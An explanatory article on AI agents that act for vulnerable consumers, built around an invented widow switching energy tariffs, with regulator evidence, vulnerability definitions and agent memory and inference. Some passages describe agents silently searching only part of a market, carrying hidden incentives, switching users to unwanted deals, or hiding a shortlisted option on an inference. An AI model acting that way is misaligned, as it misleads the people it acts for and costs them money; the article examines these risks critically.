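# AI agents that act for vulnerable consumers: adaptation, autonomy and manipulation

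## What is a consumer-side AI agent, and who is a vulnerable consumer?

A consumer-side AI agent is an AI system that acts for a consumer in dealings with companies and public services. The user gives it a goal, such as finding a cheaper phone contract or claiming a benefit, and the agent plans and carries out the steps. It can compare offers, fill in forms, cancel subscriptions, negotiate prices and make payments. AI companies began offering these agents to the general public in the mid-2020s, mainly for shopping. Regulators and consumer researchers have since asked how agents could help vulnerable consumers, who are more exposed to harm in a market because of circumstances such as illness, debt, bereavement or trouble with complex information. These consumers may have the most to gain from an agent, but they may also be the least likely to notice when it does the work badly or for someone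 else's benefit.

### An energy contract, from instruction to switch

In this invented example, a 54-year-old woman in Britain lost her husband in September. He had always dealt with the bills. In early December she opens a letter from their energy supplier. Their fixed tariff ends in January, and the supplier will move the household onto its standard variable rate unless she picks another tariff. British bills are also set to rise that month, according to *Octopus Energy Launches Prepayment Fixes as January Bills Loom* (IBTimes UK, 2026). She puts the letter in a drawer, takes it out a week later and puts it back. Then she photographs it and types to an agent on her phone: "Sort out the gas and electricity before this runs out, keep it near what we pay now, and find me a company I can ring."

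The agent has to turn that into tasks. It takes the end date, the current rates and the exit fee from the photograph. With her permission, it tries to fetch a year of usage from the online account, but the account is in her husband's name. The supplier will need to know about the death, so the agent drafts the notice and asks her whether to send it. Next it collects the tariffs on offer. Citizens Advice, in *Switch energy supplier or tariff*, tells people to check that a new tariff will work with their current meter, so the agent drops any that won't.

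Now the agent has to work out which tariff is cheapest, which depends on how much electricity the household will use. The yearly cost is 365 times the daily standing charge, plus the kilowatt-hours used times the unit rate. Suppose two tariffs are left (the rates are made up). One charges 40p a day and 28p per kilowatt-hour, and the other charges 70p a day and 24p per kilowatt-hour. Last year the couple used 3,400 kilowatt-hours, which would cost about £1,098 on the first tariff and £1,072 on the second. But only one person lives there now. At 2,200 kilowatt-hours, the first tariff is cheaper, at £762 against £784. The two tariffs cost the same at roughly 2,740 kilowatt-hours. An agent that uses last year's figure without asking whether anything at home has changed will choose the wrong contract, even if its arithmetic is correct.

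Suppose it does ask. It shows her one recommendation and a runner-up, with the yearly cost, contract length, exit fee and phone line hours, and waits for her answer. Once she agrees, the agent fills in the application, sets up the direct debit and notes the last day she can cancel. It reminds her to read the meter on the changeover date, and a few weeks later it checks that the old supplier has refunded the credit on the account.

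*Agentic AI and consumers*, by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA, 2026), outlines a very similar service. The agent watches a household's spending, looks for better deals on utilities, insurance and broadband, makes the switches the user has approved, and alerts the user before any high-impact or irreversible decision. The CMA also warns that the agent may search only part of the market without telling anyone, switch people to something they did not want, or have hidden incentives.

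### How an agent differs from a chatbot, a comparison site and a service bot

A chatbot could have explained the letter and done the sums, but she would still have had to do the rest herself, which is the hard part for someone who has twice put the letter back in the drawer. The CMA similarly distinguishes agents, which perceive their surroundings, decide and act, from chatbots, which mainly generate responses, and from older automation, which follows predefined rules. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the CMA and the UK regulators of finance, data protection and communications. In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), it says that being able to search the web, as plenty of assistants can, is not enough to make an assistant an agent, because an agent uses what it finds in a loop of planning and acting until it has finished a task with several steps.

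Comparison sites come closer, since some will start the switch for her. But they show everyone the same form. She has to supply the usage figure, notice that it describes a household of two, and remember to come back when the new contract runs out.

The supplier's own service bot may have the same technical abilities as her agent, but it acts for the supplier. Businesses already use AI agents to process refunds and handle service requests. Such a bot could renew her contract in a single exchange, but it would renew it with the supplier. A consumer-side agent is therefore distinguished from a company's by whom it acts for, not by whether it can act. Retailers' assistants such as Walmart's Sparky show how differently the two sides can measure success. Sparky's users spent 35% more per order than the average customer, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba,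 2026). Sparky may not have caused the difference, since it may simply be more popular with people who already spend more. Either way, Walmart could report the higher spending as good news, while an agent working for the shopper would have no reason to treat it as a success.

Some cases fall in between. In TechRadar's *We've removed the biggest barrier to customer AI adoption*, the British bank Starling promotes its AI tools as a way for customers to manage their money better. The tools may well do that, but the bank's interests conflict with the customer's when the customer would do best to move their savings to another bank.

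It helps to distinguish three parties: the user, the agent provider (the company or body that builds or runs the user's agent), and the seller, which here includes public services such as a benefits office. With Starling, the provider and the seller are the same company. Even when they are separate, "consumer-side" describes only the agent's stated job. The provider may have interests of its own, and the agent may not do that job faithfully.

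Agents also differ in whether they carry out decisions. *The AI Agent in the Room*, an editorial on consumer decision-making, separates advisory agents, which recommend options, from transactional agents, which execute decisions on the consumer's behalf. The widow's agent was advisory until she said yes and transactional afterwards. A system that only recommends does not fit well with the CMA's definition, under which agents do more than assist. Counting the work behind the recommendation mostly resolves this, because logging in to an account, fetching usage data and requesting quotes are all actions, even though they don't bind her to anything.

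The distinction matters mainly because she can reject a wrong recommendation before anything happens, whereas a wrong transaction takes effect unless she catches it. Advice is therefore usually much safer, though in the weeks after a death a person may approve whatever appears on the screen. How much authority to delegate and when the agent should check with her are separate design questions. On the DRCF's five-step scale from simple tool to autonomous actor, her agent is on the middle step, an "operator" that carries out a bounded job once she authorises it. The same editorial maps the leading marketing journals from 2020 to 2026 and finds that research concentrates heavily on how consumers respond to AI recommendations, with little on how they instruct an agent or how their relationship with it develops.

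### What consumer agents can do in late 2026

Most agents now reaching consumers are built for shopping. Marketplace reported in *AI agents are here to help with your online shopping* (2026) that Meta, OpenAI and others are rolling out agents that take instructions and buy things online. In November OpenAI unveiled Wallet, which connects to American Express, Visa and Mastercard and lets an agent pay within limits the customer sets. Target's customers can describe an occasion to ChatGPT, get product suggestions and buy the items in a single checkout.

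It is less certain that retailers will allow these agents. Amazon blocks outside agents, and *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes retailers setting different limits. Even an agent built to search the whole market can therefore search only the retailers that allow it.

Wahba reports that in autumn 2026 Visa told 22 personal agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with each agent making 15 shopping trips. Only 57% of the trips ended in a purchase or even a suggestion that met the shopper's needs. Many agents misread the preferences they had, or failed to identify what they needed to ask, such as whether the television had to work for gaming. This is the same kind of failure as the unasked question about the widow's household, here with ordinary goods. An energy contract is harder to choose in at least one way, because it runs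 for a year or more and the buyer may not find out that it was the wrong one until the bills arrive.

Visa has a business interest in agents that pay by card, which makes the unflattering result easier to believe. But the test covered only three products, and the result is an average over 22 agents that were surely not equally good, so it doesn't show whether the best of them would have managed.

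Shoppers seem to have reached a similar view, as many use AI to help them shop but far fewer trust it to buy for them. NPR's *What to know before using AI agents for Black Friday shopping* (2026) reports a National Retail Federation finding that 59% of US shoppers planned to use AI for their holiday shopping over the Black Friday weekend. While 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, Wahba reports that only 23% trust it to handle transactions for them. Wahba also cites a Bain analysis in which AI assistants account for under 1% of traffic to retailers' websites.

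The widow needs help with household bills, and the DRCF cites Nous, a British service that finds the best deal on them, as an example of how agents could guide people through a switch or carry it out. The DRCF also expects agents to particularly benefit people with disabilities or limited English, because an agent can simplify the steps, read a page aloud or translate it. In March 2026, however, the CMA found that consumer-facing agents were mostly narrow, took simple actions and asked the user to confirm them. Wallet has since loosened the confirmation requirement for shopping. The full journey from a photographed letter to a refunded credit balance is still closer to the CMA's illustration than to an everyday product.

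### Is the widow a vulnerable consumer?

Most people would say yes without much thought. The best-known legal definition in Europe has trouble with her all the same.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 normally judges a sales practice by its effect on the average consumer, who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. It makes an exception for a clearly identifiable group whose members are particularly vulnerable to the practice because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, if the trader could reasonably foresee this. The practice is then judged by its effect on the average member of that group. The widow might qualify because of her age if she were 84, but at 54, healthy and no more credulous than her neighbours, she doesn't qualify unless grief counts as a mental infirmity.

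There is a decent case for defining vulnerability by groups. A supplier drafting a renewal letter cannot know each reader's state of mind, but it can know that some readers are very old or partially sighted. Courts also get a test they can apply without anyone prying into a customer's private life. But the groups are a poor match for the people who are actually vulnerable, as lawmakers have partly conceded. In 2021 guidance, the European Commission treated the directive's list as open-ended, and the UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 adds a person's circumstances to age, health and credulity.

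The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, starts from circumstances. In the FCA's *Financial Lives 2024 survey* (2025), a vulnerable consumer is someone who, because of their personal circumstances, is especially susceptible to harm, particularly when a firm does not take appropriate care. The FCA sorts those circumstances under four "drivers":

- health: conditions or illnesses that greatly reduce a person's ability to carry out day-to-day activities;
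- life events, such as bereavement, job loss or the end of a relationship;
- resilience, meaning a low ability to withstand financial or emotional shocks;
- capability, meaning little knowledge of financial matters, little confidence with money, or weak skills in other relevant areas such as digital technology.

On this measure, 49% of UK adults, or 26.4 million people, had at least one characteristic of vulnerability in 2024, down from 52% two years earlier. Low resilience was the most common driver at 26%, followed by life events (20%), low capability (17%) and health (9%). More than a third of the people affected had characteristics under two or more drivers. The figures come from 17,950 interviews in the 2024 round of the FCA's *Financial Lives survey*, the latest since the survey began in 2017.

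In the same data, the link between age and vulnerability depends on the driver. Poor health affects 18% of people aged 75 and over and 4% of those aged 18 to 24, while low resilience affects 12% and 34%. An agent that knows only that someone is elderly can therefore infer something about their likely health, but almost nothing about whether they can absorb a surprise bill. The overall figures are weaker evidence against using age as a proxy. In 2024, 53% of the youngest group showed a characteristic of vulnerability, against 44% of the oldest, but the figure for the oldest had fallen by 14 points in two years and was above that of the young in 2022. Part of the fall probably comes from a change in method, because the FCA could no longer weight its results by internet use. It thinks the 2024 survey slightly under-counts people who are cut off from digital services, half of whom were 75 or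 over in 2022.

The FCA's approach covers the widow for the first twelve months after her bereavement, then stops, whatever state she is in, unless another driver applies. It also covers many people who are managing. Only 13% of bereaved adults told the FCA that their loss had led to any problem with their finances or with financial services, compared with 37% after an income shock such as redundancy and 33% after a relationship breakdown.

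That 13% is weak grounds for reassurance about her, because it mostly describes people who had lost a parent. The category combines the death of a parent, partner or child, and 4.7% of adults reported a parent's death in the previous year, compared with 1.0% who reported a partner's. Far fewer people in the category will have lost the person who paid the gas bill. The questions were also about finances and financial services, which include energy contracts only marginally.

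### Vulnerability as a relation to the market

Researchers have mostly stopped asking what is wrong with the consumer. In an influential 2005 article, Stacey Menzel Baker, James Gentry and Terri Rittenburg described consumer vulnerability as a state of powerlessness that arises from an imbalance in dealings with the market, when the person lacks control. Personal traits contribute to it, as do passing states such as grief and outside conditions. On this account, the widow is vulnerable when she receives the renewal letter, because the supplier chooses for her if she does nothing, but she may not be vulnerable at all in the supermarket. They also warn against confusing real vulnerability with the kind that onlookers assume, and many widows would be irritated to find that an agent had listed them as vulnerable.

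*When the road is rocky* (Sudbury-Riley, Hunter-Jones and colleagues, 2024), a study of people going through end-of-life care, found that vulnerability rose and fell over time. It also found that the companions at the patient's side were vulnerable themselves while having a large influence on how things went. The widow was in that position before September, and her daughter may be in it now, if she is the relative who offers to help with the paperwork. An agent that assumes the nearest family member is the steady one could easily be wrong.

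In 2014, the philosophers Catriona Mackenzie, Wendy Rogers and Susan Dodds sorted vulnerability by its source. Some is inherent in having a body and depending on other people. Some is situational, like having to deal with an account in a dead man's name by a January deadline. They called the third source pathogenic, which includes cases where a response meant to reduce vulnerability makes it worse. Neither the EU's definition nor the FCA's covers this third source, though it is the most directly relevant to AI agents. If the widow's agent handles every bill for five years and then its provider closes down or doubles the fee, she may be less able to cope than she was on the day she found the letter. But because everyone is inherently vulnerable, regulators and engineers cannot use the taxonomy to separate vulnerable consumers from others.

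Natali Helberger and colleagues take universality further in their work on digital vulnerability from the early 2020s. They argue that digital markets leave every consumer exposed, because sellers hold the data, design the environment in which people choose, and can adjust it to find or even create a weak moment. Their account includes what the seller can see and do, which the other accounts underplay. It applies to the widow as soon as she starts looking for tariffs online, and it also applied to her husband, who was good with bills. It explains less about why she is worse placed than he was, because her difficulty began with a sheet of paper in a drawer.

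All of these definitions are easiest to use when somebody can see the problem. *Consumer vulnerability within digital platforms as service ecosystems* (2026) sorts cases by whether the consumer recognises the vulnerability, a third party does, or nobody does. In the last case, which the paper calls unobserved, a structural disadvantage stays invisible to the consumer and to outsiders. Suppose the couple had overpaid for six years because the husband renewed with the same supplier each winter. They would have lost money every month, but neither would have felt powerless and no survey would have flagged them as powerless. The paper is conceptual and does not count such cases, which would be hard to do because nobody notices them.

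For thinking about agents, the most useful definition of "vulnerable circumstances" is a broad one that covers any condition, lasting or temporary, that raises a person's risk of harm in a market or weakens their ability to protect their own interests. It keeps the FCA's focus on circumstances but drops the twelve-month limit, and it allows for harm caused by the seller's design or by the agent itself. The widow meets this definition in December, may not in June, and may again the following winter when another letter arrives. Because the definition is so broad, an agent can't tell from a birth date or a death certificate whether she needs different treatment this week, so it has to ask her or infer it from what she does.

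## Why build agents for vulnerable consumers?

The widow has a job she can't face, and an agent could do it for her. The general argument for building agents for vulnerable consumers has four premises:

1. Markets and public services demand time, attention and confidence.
2. People in vulnerable circumstances have less of these to spare.
3. They therefore pay more than other people, or miss money they are due.
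4. An agent can supply the missing effort.

The CMA made most of this argument in March 2026, in *Agentic AI and consumers*. It said that understanding tariffs, switching providers, managing subscriptions and resolving complaints all take time and thought, and that this is hardest on households with less time or confidence. It argued that an agent could take over much of that work. The CMA gave no figures, but those available elsewhere support some of its premises much better than others.

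### How much work, and who can spare it

Being a consumer takes work. The UK government has estimated that people spend £1.6 billion a year on subscriptions they don't want, though they could presumably cancel many of them in a few minutes. Using public services can take much more work. Personal Independence Payment is the main disability benefit for working-age adults in England and Wales. Claimants normally have one month to return a long form about how their condition affects daily life, and the condition itself makes the form harder to fill in.

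It is harder to show that hardship itself uses up attention. In a 2013 study, Anandi Mani, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues asked shoppers in a New Jersey mall to think about paying for a car repair, then gave them reasoning tests. Poorer shoppers did about as well as richer ones when the imagined repair was cheap, but much worse when it cost $1,500. However, when Michael O'Donnell and colleagues re-ran 20 studies of scarcity in 2021, they mostly found much smaller effects or none.

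The premise holds up reasonably well without that research. Illness, debt and bereavement all bring paperwork, so people in these circumstances have more to do even if they can concentrate as well as ever. The widow has to deal with a death certificate, a bank and an account in someone else's name, and the person who used to handle such things has died.

### The loyalty penalty and unclaimed benefits

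British regulators call the extra amount that companies charge customers who stay with them the "loyalty penalty". In 2018 Citizens Advice made a formal complaint to the CMA about it, estimating it at £4.1 billion a year across mobile phones, broadband, home insurance, mortgages and savings. The CMA investigated and estimated about £4 billion. That figure is now old, and regulators have since restricted some of the practices behind it. The estimate also covers every customer who stayed, including many who are financially comfortable, so it doesn't show that vulnerable people pay more than their share.

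The energy market provides better evidence on that point. The CMA's 2016 investigation found that 35% of people with household incomes above £36,000 had switched supplier in the previous three years, compared with 20% of those below £18,000. This fits the argument, though a shortage of effort may explain only part of the gap. Poorer households were more likely to have prepayment meters, which had fewer cheap tariffs, and some owed their supplier money, which can prevent a switch.

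The sums are larger for unclaimed benefits. Policy in Practice, a company that sells benefits software to councils, estimated in 2024 that people in Britain miss out on about £23 billion a year in benefits and discounted tariffs. The company has an interest in a high figure, and the estimate depends on modelling who is eligible, but even half that amount would be nearly three times the loyalty penalty that the CMA found. People also leave benefits unclaimed because they feel ashamed, expect a refusal or have never heard of them, and an agent that fills in forms would help only some of these people.

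The widow may have more to lose from a missed benefit than from a poor choice of tariff. The two tariffs on her shortlist differ by £22 a year. If her husband paid enough National Insurance, she can also claim Bereavement Support Payment, which is worth thousands of pounds, but she has to claim within three months of his death to get the full amount. He died in September and it is now December. An agent that only sorts out her gas and electricity, as she asked, could choose the right tariff and let that deadline pass.

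Even so, public services have barely begun to prepare for agents. In *Latest Agentic Score*, Tom Loosemore (2026), a founding partner of the consultancy Public Digital, knew of no senior figure in the UK government who had published a position on agents that use public services on citizens' behalf. He argues that the government should not simply adopt the rules that emerge for shopping, because a mistake by a public service can do much more damage and be harder to put right.

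### Does it help when someone else does the work?

An American experiment from 2012 comes close to testing the last premise, though the help came from people rather than AI agents. Eric Bettinger, Bridget Terry Long and colleagues worked with the tax preparation chain H&R Block to help low- and middle-income families apply for federal student aid. Staff had just completed each family's tax return and used it to fill in most of the application, which took them under ten minutes. Other families received an estimate of the aid they could get but no help with the form. Among high school seniors, the help raised the share who later completed two years of college from 28% to 36%. The estimate alone had no detectable effect.

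So these families needed someone to fill in the form, and telling them about the money was not enough. The method reused information the families had already given, so an agent could copy it. But trained staff did the work, face to face, on a single form they knew well.

AI agents now do some of the same things for the public. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026) reports that they already research, fill in forms and complain on people's behalf, and are beginning to make payments, though only to a limited extent. Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November 2026, and the CMA (2026) expects similar products within months. This doesn't show that agents do the work well enough. The shopping agents in Visa's test often didn't, and someone who turned to an agent because they were exhausted is badly placed to spot a poor suggestion.

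### A design for an agent on the consumer's side

The fullest proposal for such an agent comes from service research, the branch of management studies that examines how people experience services. In *Addressing vulnerability in customer experience with AI-agents*, Jha, Wright, Singhal and colleagues (2026) warn that AI agents may put the interests of powerful service providers first. They want independent third parties to build personal agents that represent the consumer instead. This conceptual paper draws together earlier research, adapts an existing theory and illustrates the result with vignettes. It does not test an agent, so it provides no evidence that one would leave anyone better off.

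Economists developed agency theory to analyse what happens when one party, the principal, relies on another, the agent, to act for it. Problems arise when the agent knows more than the principal and wants something different. The principal can monitor the agent, or pay it in a way that aligns their interests, but both cost something. Consumers are often principals. Someone who asks a financial company where to invest depends on people who understand the products better and may earn more from some recommendations than from others.

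Jha and colleagues combine this with perceived control, a person's belief that they can influence what happens to them. Their framework has five design attributes for a personal agent, all intended to shift perceived control from the service provider to the consumer. The Cambridge Service Alliance's *Are Service Providers Ready for a Future with Personal AI-Agents?* (2026), an article by Jha for a business audience, stresses that consumers should decide how much autonomy and authority their agent has, and that designers should build agents from the start to work with other platforms and agents. The widow's agent had trouble working with another platform early on, when it couldn't access a year of usage data in her husband's account.

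The paper then sorts agents into four roles with a two-by-two framework. One axis is how far the goals of the consumer and the service provider align. A hospital and its patient both want the patient to turn up for the appointment, while an energy supplier may do better if a customer forgets to switch. The other axis is the level of control that each side has. The four roles are:

- **Service orchestrator:** coordinates everyday tasks across services. Jha's example of a company that might build one is the comparison site Uswitch.
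- **Protective sentinel:** guards the user's interests and warns of risks, a role Jha suggests for cybersecurity companies such as CrowdStrike.
- **Reliable intermediary:** judging by the name, passes information and decisions faithfully between the user and the service.
- **Autonomous ally:** presumably the role with the most freedom to act without checking first.

*AI could rebalance power between people and the services they use* (Stafford, 2026) describes three people such an agent might help: an older person choosing an energy tariff, a patient managing several appointments and a parent dealing with the benefits system. The parent might need an orchestrator to gather documents on Monday and a sentinel to catch a wrong decision on Friday, so one agent would probably have to switch between roles.

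Designing for perceived control seems risky. The widow could feel in charge of an agent that had put her on the wrong tariff, or uneasy about one that had saved her hundreds of pounds. Agency theory also applies to the new agent. She already depended on a supplier she couldn't easily monitor, and now she depends on an agent provider too. The paper proposes that independent third parties build the agents, but in an article for businesses, Jha encourages service companies to pick the role that suits their own strategy, which weakens that proposal considerably.

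### What three letters and a phone line achieved

Even if all four premises are true, they don't show that an agent is the best remedy. The strongest evidence for an alternative comes from Ofgem, the British energy regulator, which ran five randomised controlled trials of collective switching, where an intermediary negotiates one tariff for a large group of customers. Ofgem chose people who had been on their supplier's default tariff for at least three years, and sent the treatment groups three letters.

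The first trial ran from February to April 2018 with 50,000 customers of one large supplier. Ofgem (2018) randomly assigned them to receive letters from the regulator, letters from their own supplier, or no letters. Partway through, Ofgem added another group, whose last letter came from the regulator in an envelope with the supplier's branding. The letters offered an exclusive tariff from the comparison service Energyhelpline and help to switch (Ofgem, *Active Choice Collective Switch*, 2018). Customers could see a personal estimate of their savings without looking up their existing tariff. Those who got in touch also received results from a search of the open market.

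Ofgem's *Eight times as many people get a better deal* reported that 22.4% of customers in the groups that received letters switched, compared with 2.6% of the control group. Almost a quarter of those who switched through Energyhelpline were over 75. The BBC's *Energy switch trial brings savings* reported that switchers saved at least £261 a year each.

This is good evidence that people who have ignored a market for years will act if it becomes easy enough. We can't tell how much of the effect came from saving them effort, because the letters also told people how much they could save, offered an exclusive tariff and, in some groups, carried the regulator's name. Nearly four in five still did nothing. Some of them may have been content with their existing deal or suspicious of the letter, but others will have set it aside and forgotten it. An agent already monitoring their contracts might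 have helped that last group.

We learn less from the trials about the poorest customers. To keep the trials simple to run, Ofgem (2019) excluded people who received the Warm Home Discount, a rebate for low-income households, and those with prepayment or smart meters. It included customers on the Priority Services Register, which suppliers keep for people who need extra support because of age, illness or disability. These customers normally switch far less than others, but Ofgem's *Record numbers of people save money* reports that they switched almost as often in the final trial. In the same trial, 71% of all those who switched through Energyhelpline did so by phone.

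A fair trial of an energy agent would therefore compare it with letters and a phone line as well as with doing nothing. The agent would have one clear advantage over a collective switch, which happens only once. When the new tariff ends, the customer gets another letter and has to act again.

### Defaults, price rules and advisers

Sometimes it is better to remove a task than to build an agent to do it. Households used to have to apply to their energy supplier for much of the help offered by the Warm Home Discount. Since 2022, most eligible households in England and Wales have received it automatically, because the government matches its benefit records with suppliers' customer records. No agent could improve on this for the households that receive the discount automatically, because they don't have to do anything, own a phone or trust anyone with a password.

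A default like this needs an institution that holds the right data and wants people to have the money. Data matching can identify a household on a qualifying benefit, but it doesn't reveal that the widow wants a company she can phone, or that her electricity use has fallen by a third since the autumn.

Price rules protect people who do nothing. Since January 2019 Ofgem has capped the rates that suppliers can charge on default tariffs, which limits the widow's loss if she never opens the letter. Since January 2022 the FCA has banned home and motor insurers from quoting existing customers more than equivalent new customers. These rules cover everyone in the market at once, including people no agent would reach.

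They have drawbacks too. If a company can no longer overcharge loyal customers, it has less reason to offer bargains to new ones, so people who used to shop around may pay more. A cap may also convince customers that they don't need to shop around. Cornwall Insight, an energy consultancy, says that Ofgem designed its collective switch trials partly to see how the cap affected switching. The comparison site USave, which has an interest in people shopping around, passed on warnings from Ofgem and consumer groups not to rely on the cap because better deals were available. That was sound advice in 2019, but by the end of 2021 wholesale prices had soared, dozens of suppliers had failed, and the capped default was the cheapest tariff for many households. An agent looking for a better deal for them would have found nothing, while the cap still kept their bills below what suppliers would otherwise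 have charged.

Human advisers are the alternative that an agent would find hardest to beat on quality. A good adviser would ask the widow how she was managing, learn that her husband had died in September and tell her about the bereavement payment, even though she had come in about her gas bill. The adviser could also ring the supplier with her in the room. But advice services have limited hours and long queues, and few people would book an appointment every year to compare broadband contracts. The best arrangement may be for the adviser to use the agent, which could fetch documents and draft forms while the adviser spent the appointment finding out what had gone wrong.

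The case for an agent is therefore strongest for recurring tasks that depend on details only the person knows, and weakest where a rule or an automatic payment could solve the problem for everyone. Agents could also strengthen one of these alternatives, collective switching. Consumer Reports' *Building Consumer Agency* describes personal advocates that would spot patterns across many consumers and organise them to act together. Such agents could run a collective switch every year without anyone having to answer a letter.

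### Can the people who need an agent use one?

Before an agent saves any effort, the user has to choose one, connect accounts, prove who they are and explain what they want. The widow would have to do this in the same months as the funeral and the probate forms. Someone who doesn't go online, or whose condition makes it hard to put a goal into words, may never manage to set one up. Trust is another obstacle, since most people are still unwilling to let AI handle transactions.

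The Ofgem trials show that older customers and those who need extra support will use help that arrives by post and works over the phone. An agent with a voice line could copy much of that approach if a relative or an adviser set it up, ideally before a crisis. But the trials tested a regulator's letter about one tariff, and people would need much more trust to hand their household accounts over to an AI system.

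If confident people adopt agents first, the others could end up worse off than if agents had never existed. Suppose a broadband company makes an extra £100 a year from each of 60 customers who never switch, and spends that £6,000 on discounts for new customers. Then 30 of the 60 get agents and start switching. To keep its discounts, the company would have to make £200 extra from each of the remaining 30, up from £100. It might cut the discounts instead, and competition or regulators might stop the increase, so this outcome is far from certain. But the risk is a reason to judge agents by how people without them fare, and to keep price rules in place while agents spread.

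### What effort cannot fix

The effort argument assumes that better choices are available to people who have the energy to make them. Someone whose unavoidable costs exceed their income may not have better choices. *Consumer Autonomy or Illusion?* (Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana, 2025) uses a formal model to show how even a perfectly rational consumer can run out of money early.

The consumer in their model starts with some assets and decides how much to spend in each period. The aim is to get as much satisfaction as possible over time, with later satisfaction counting for less than satisfaction now. Each extra pound spent in a period adds less than the one before. What is left after spending earns a return, and new income arrives:

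next period's assets = return × (this period's assets − spending) + income

The consumer can't spend more than they have. The paper then adds constraints one at a time: payments the consumer has to make, impulse purchases that algorithms encourage, and income that varies with unstable working hours. Each can lead to early ruin, even though the consumer plans as well as possible within those limits.

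A simplified example with invented figures shows the effect of obligatory payments. Suppose savings earn nothing, so the return in the formula is 1. A household has £600 in savings and an income of £1,500 a month, but its rent, food, energy and debt repayments come to £1,560. It has to draw £60 a month from its savings, which run out after ten months. Careful planning can't prevent this, because the household has no optional spending to cut.

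An agent can change the result only by changing one of the amounts. If it saved the household £261 a year on energy, as switching did for people in Ofgem's first trial, the monthly shortfall would drop from £60 to about £38. The household's savings would still run out, but not until the sixteenth month. The extra time would be useful because an illness might pass or someone might find a job.

The model leaves out borrowing, including the expensive credit that a real household would probably turn to next. It also treats obligatory payments as fixed, but the paper's examples include subscriptions and hidden fees, which an agent could sometimes cancel or challenge. Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana recommend changes to the system and education that helps people work out what they value spending money on. An agent might help with the education by asking people whether they really wanted a purchase, but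 it can't stop an employer from changing the rota with three days' notice.

For a household like this one, an agent would do best to look for unclaimed benefits before cheaper tariffs. A benefit worth more than £60 a month would close the gap. If the household already receives everything it is entitled to, it needs a higher income or a lower rent, and an agent can do little about either.

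## How does an agent adapt to a person's needs?

An agent can adapt to a person's needs by changing how it writes, which options it shows, when it gets in touch and what it does by itself. To do this well, it needs to know something about the person, which it can learn from what they say, from records of earlier dealings and by inference. For example, a household that can't cover its bills needs a benefits check before a cheaper tariff, but an agent will only get that order right if it knows something about the household.

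### From a request to a shortlist

The widow asked for a company she could ring, so the agent can drop every supplier without a phone line. If it stores her request, it can do the same next winter without asking again.

An inferred preference is less clear-cut. Suppose the agent's records show that she answers short messages within an hour but left an online form untouched for nine days. The agent infers that she finds online forms hard, and adds a £60 penalty to any tariff that requires her to enter meter readings on a website. A third tariff, at £730 a year, now scores £790, so it ranks below the two on her shortlist, at £762 and £784, and she never sees it. She pays £32 a year more to avoid the website. She might think that worth it, but she never said so and doesn't know she had the choice.

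Based on the same inference, the agent could send her one short question at a time, in the morning when she tends to reply, and fill in the form for her to check. She can see those changes and object to them, but she can't see that a tariff is missing from a shortlist. An agent that alters a shortlist because of an inference should therefore show her what it left out and how much the omission costs her.

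Researchers in human-computer interaction call a system "adaptable" if the user changes it and "adaptive" if it changes itself. The user of an adaptable agent might choose larger text, a cap on payments or a rule to phone rather than write. In a 2004 experiment with software menus, Leah Findlater and Joanna McGrenere found that people worked more slowly with a menu that rearranged itself than with a fixed one, and that most preferred a menu they could rearrange themselves. But a woman who puts letters in a drawer instead of dealing with them is unlikely to work through a settings page. The agent could propose a change, such as phoning her rather than writing, and save her answer as a setting.

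### What assistants already remember

ChatGPT's memory shows how far consumer products have moved towards adapting by themselves. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the first version in 2024 relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember something. Since 2025 a background process has also drawn on past chats, and a 2026 upgrade made that process the basis of the memory system. Users can read a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, correct it, and say which topics it should bring up. They can also see and delete the information that shaped a particular answer, as Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier* explains.

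Even before the upgrade, users had asked for very few of these memories. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined 2,050 memories from 80 people who donated their ChatGPT histories, and found that only 4% came from a request to remember or forget something. Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found almost the same share among 7,051 memories from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Both teams searched for phrases such as "remember this", so they will have missed some requests, though surely not enough to account for the rest of the memories. OpenAI's policy was that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asked, but Dash and colleagues found health information in the memories of 35% of their participants.

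Stored notes can also make a passing problem look permanent. Zaman and Hoque give examples, with identifying details altered. In one, a question about a cough became a note about a persistent cough. Another note recorded that the user's electricity had gone off because of a disconnection. That note would be very useful to an energy agent at first, but a year later, with the debt paid, it could lead the agent to steer the user away from good contracts.

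Those records end in February 2026, before the latest upgrade. OpenAI reports that the new system revises memories as time passes, so that a trip planned for July becomes one the user took. Grief and money trouble are harder to update because they have no set end date. An agent can't work out from the calendar when to stop treating the widow as newly bereaved.

### Inferring debt, dementia or illness

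An agent can remember facts that the user supplied, and it can also infer things the user never said. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a woman who asks ChatGPT to help her write an email requesting sick leave. She hasn't described her job, her health or her relationship with her manager, but a language model can make a plausible guess about each.

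An agent with access to a bank account has much more evidence of a person's needs. Returned direct debits and payday loans suggest debt, and frequent payments for hospital parking suggest illness. A person's wording gives clues too. *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs* (2026) cites several studies in which language models inferred depression, stress and suicidal thoughts from text.

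Bank records may also contain early signs of cognitive decline. *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine et al., 2025) compared 16,742 people in the UK who had lost the capacity to manage their money with 50,226 similar bank customers. The study dated the loss by the registration of a power of attorney, which lets someone else act for the account holder, and traced both groups over the preceding ten years. The people who lost capacity became less active in many parts of daily life, and logged in to online banking about one fewer time a month. That difference is clear across thousands of people but is almost no use for detecting decline in one person, who may log in less for other reasons, such as a holiday. A detector that combined many of the study's 344 measures would do better.

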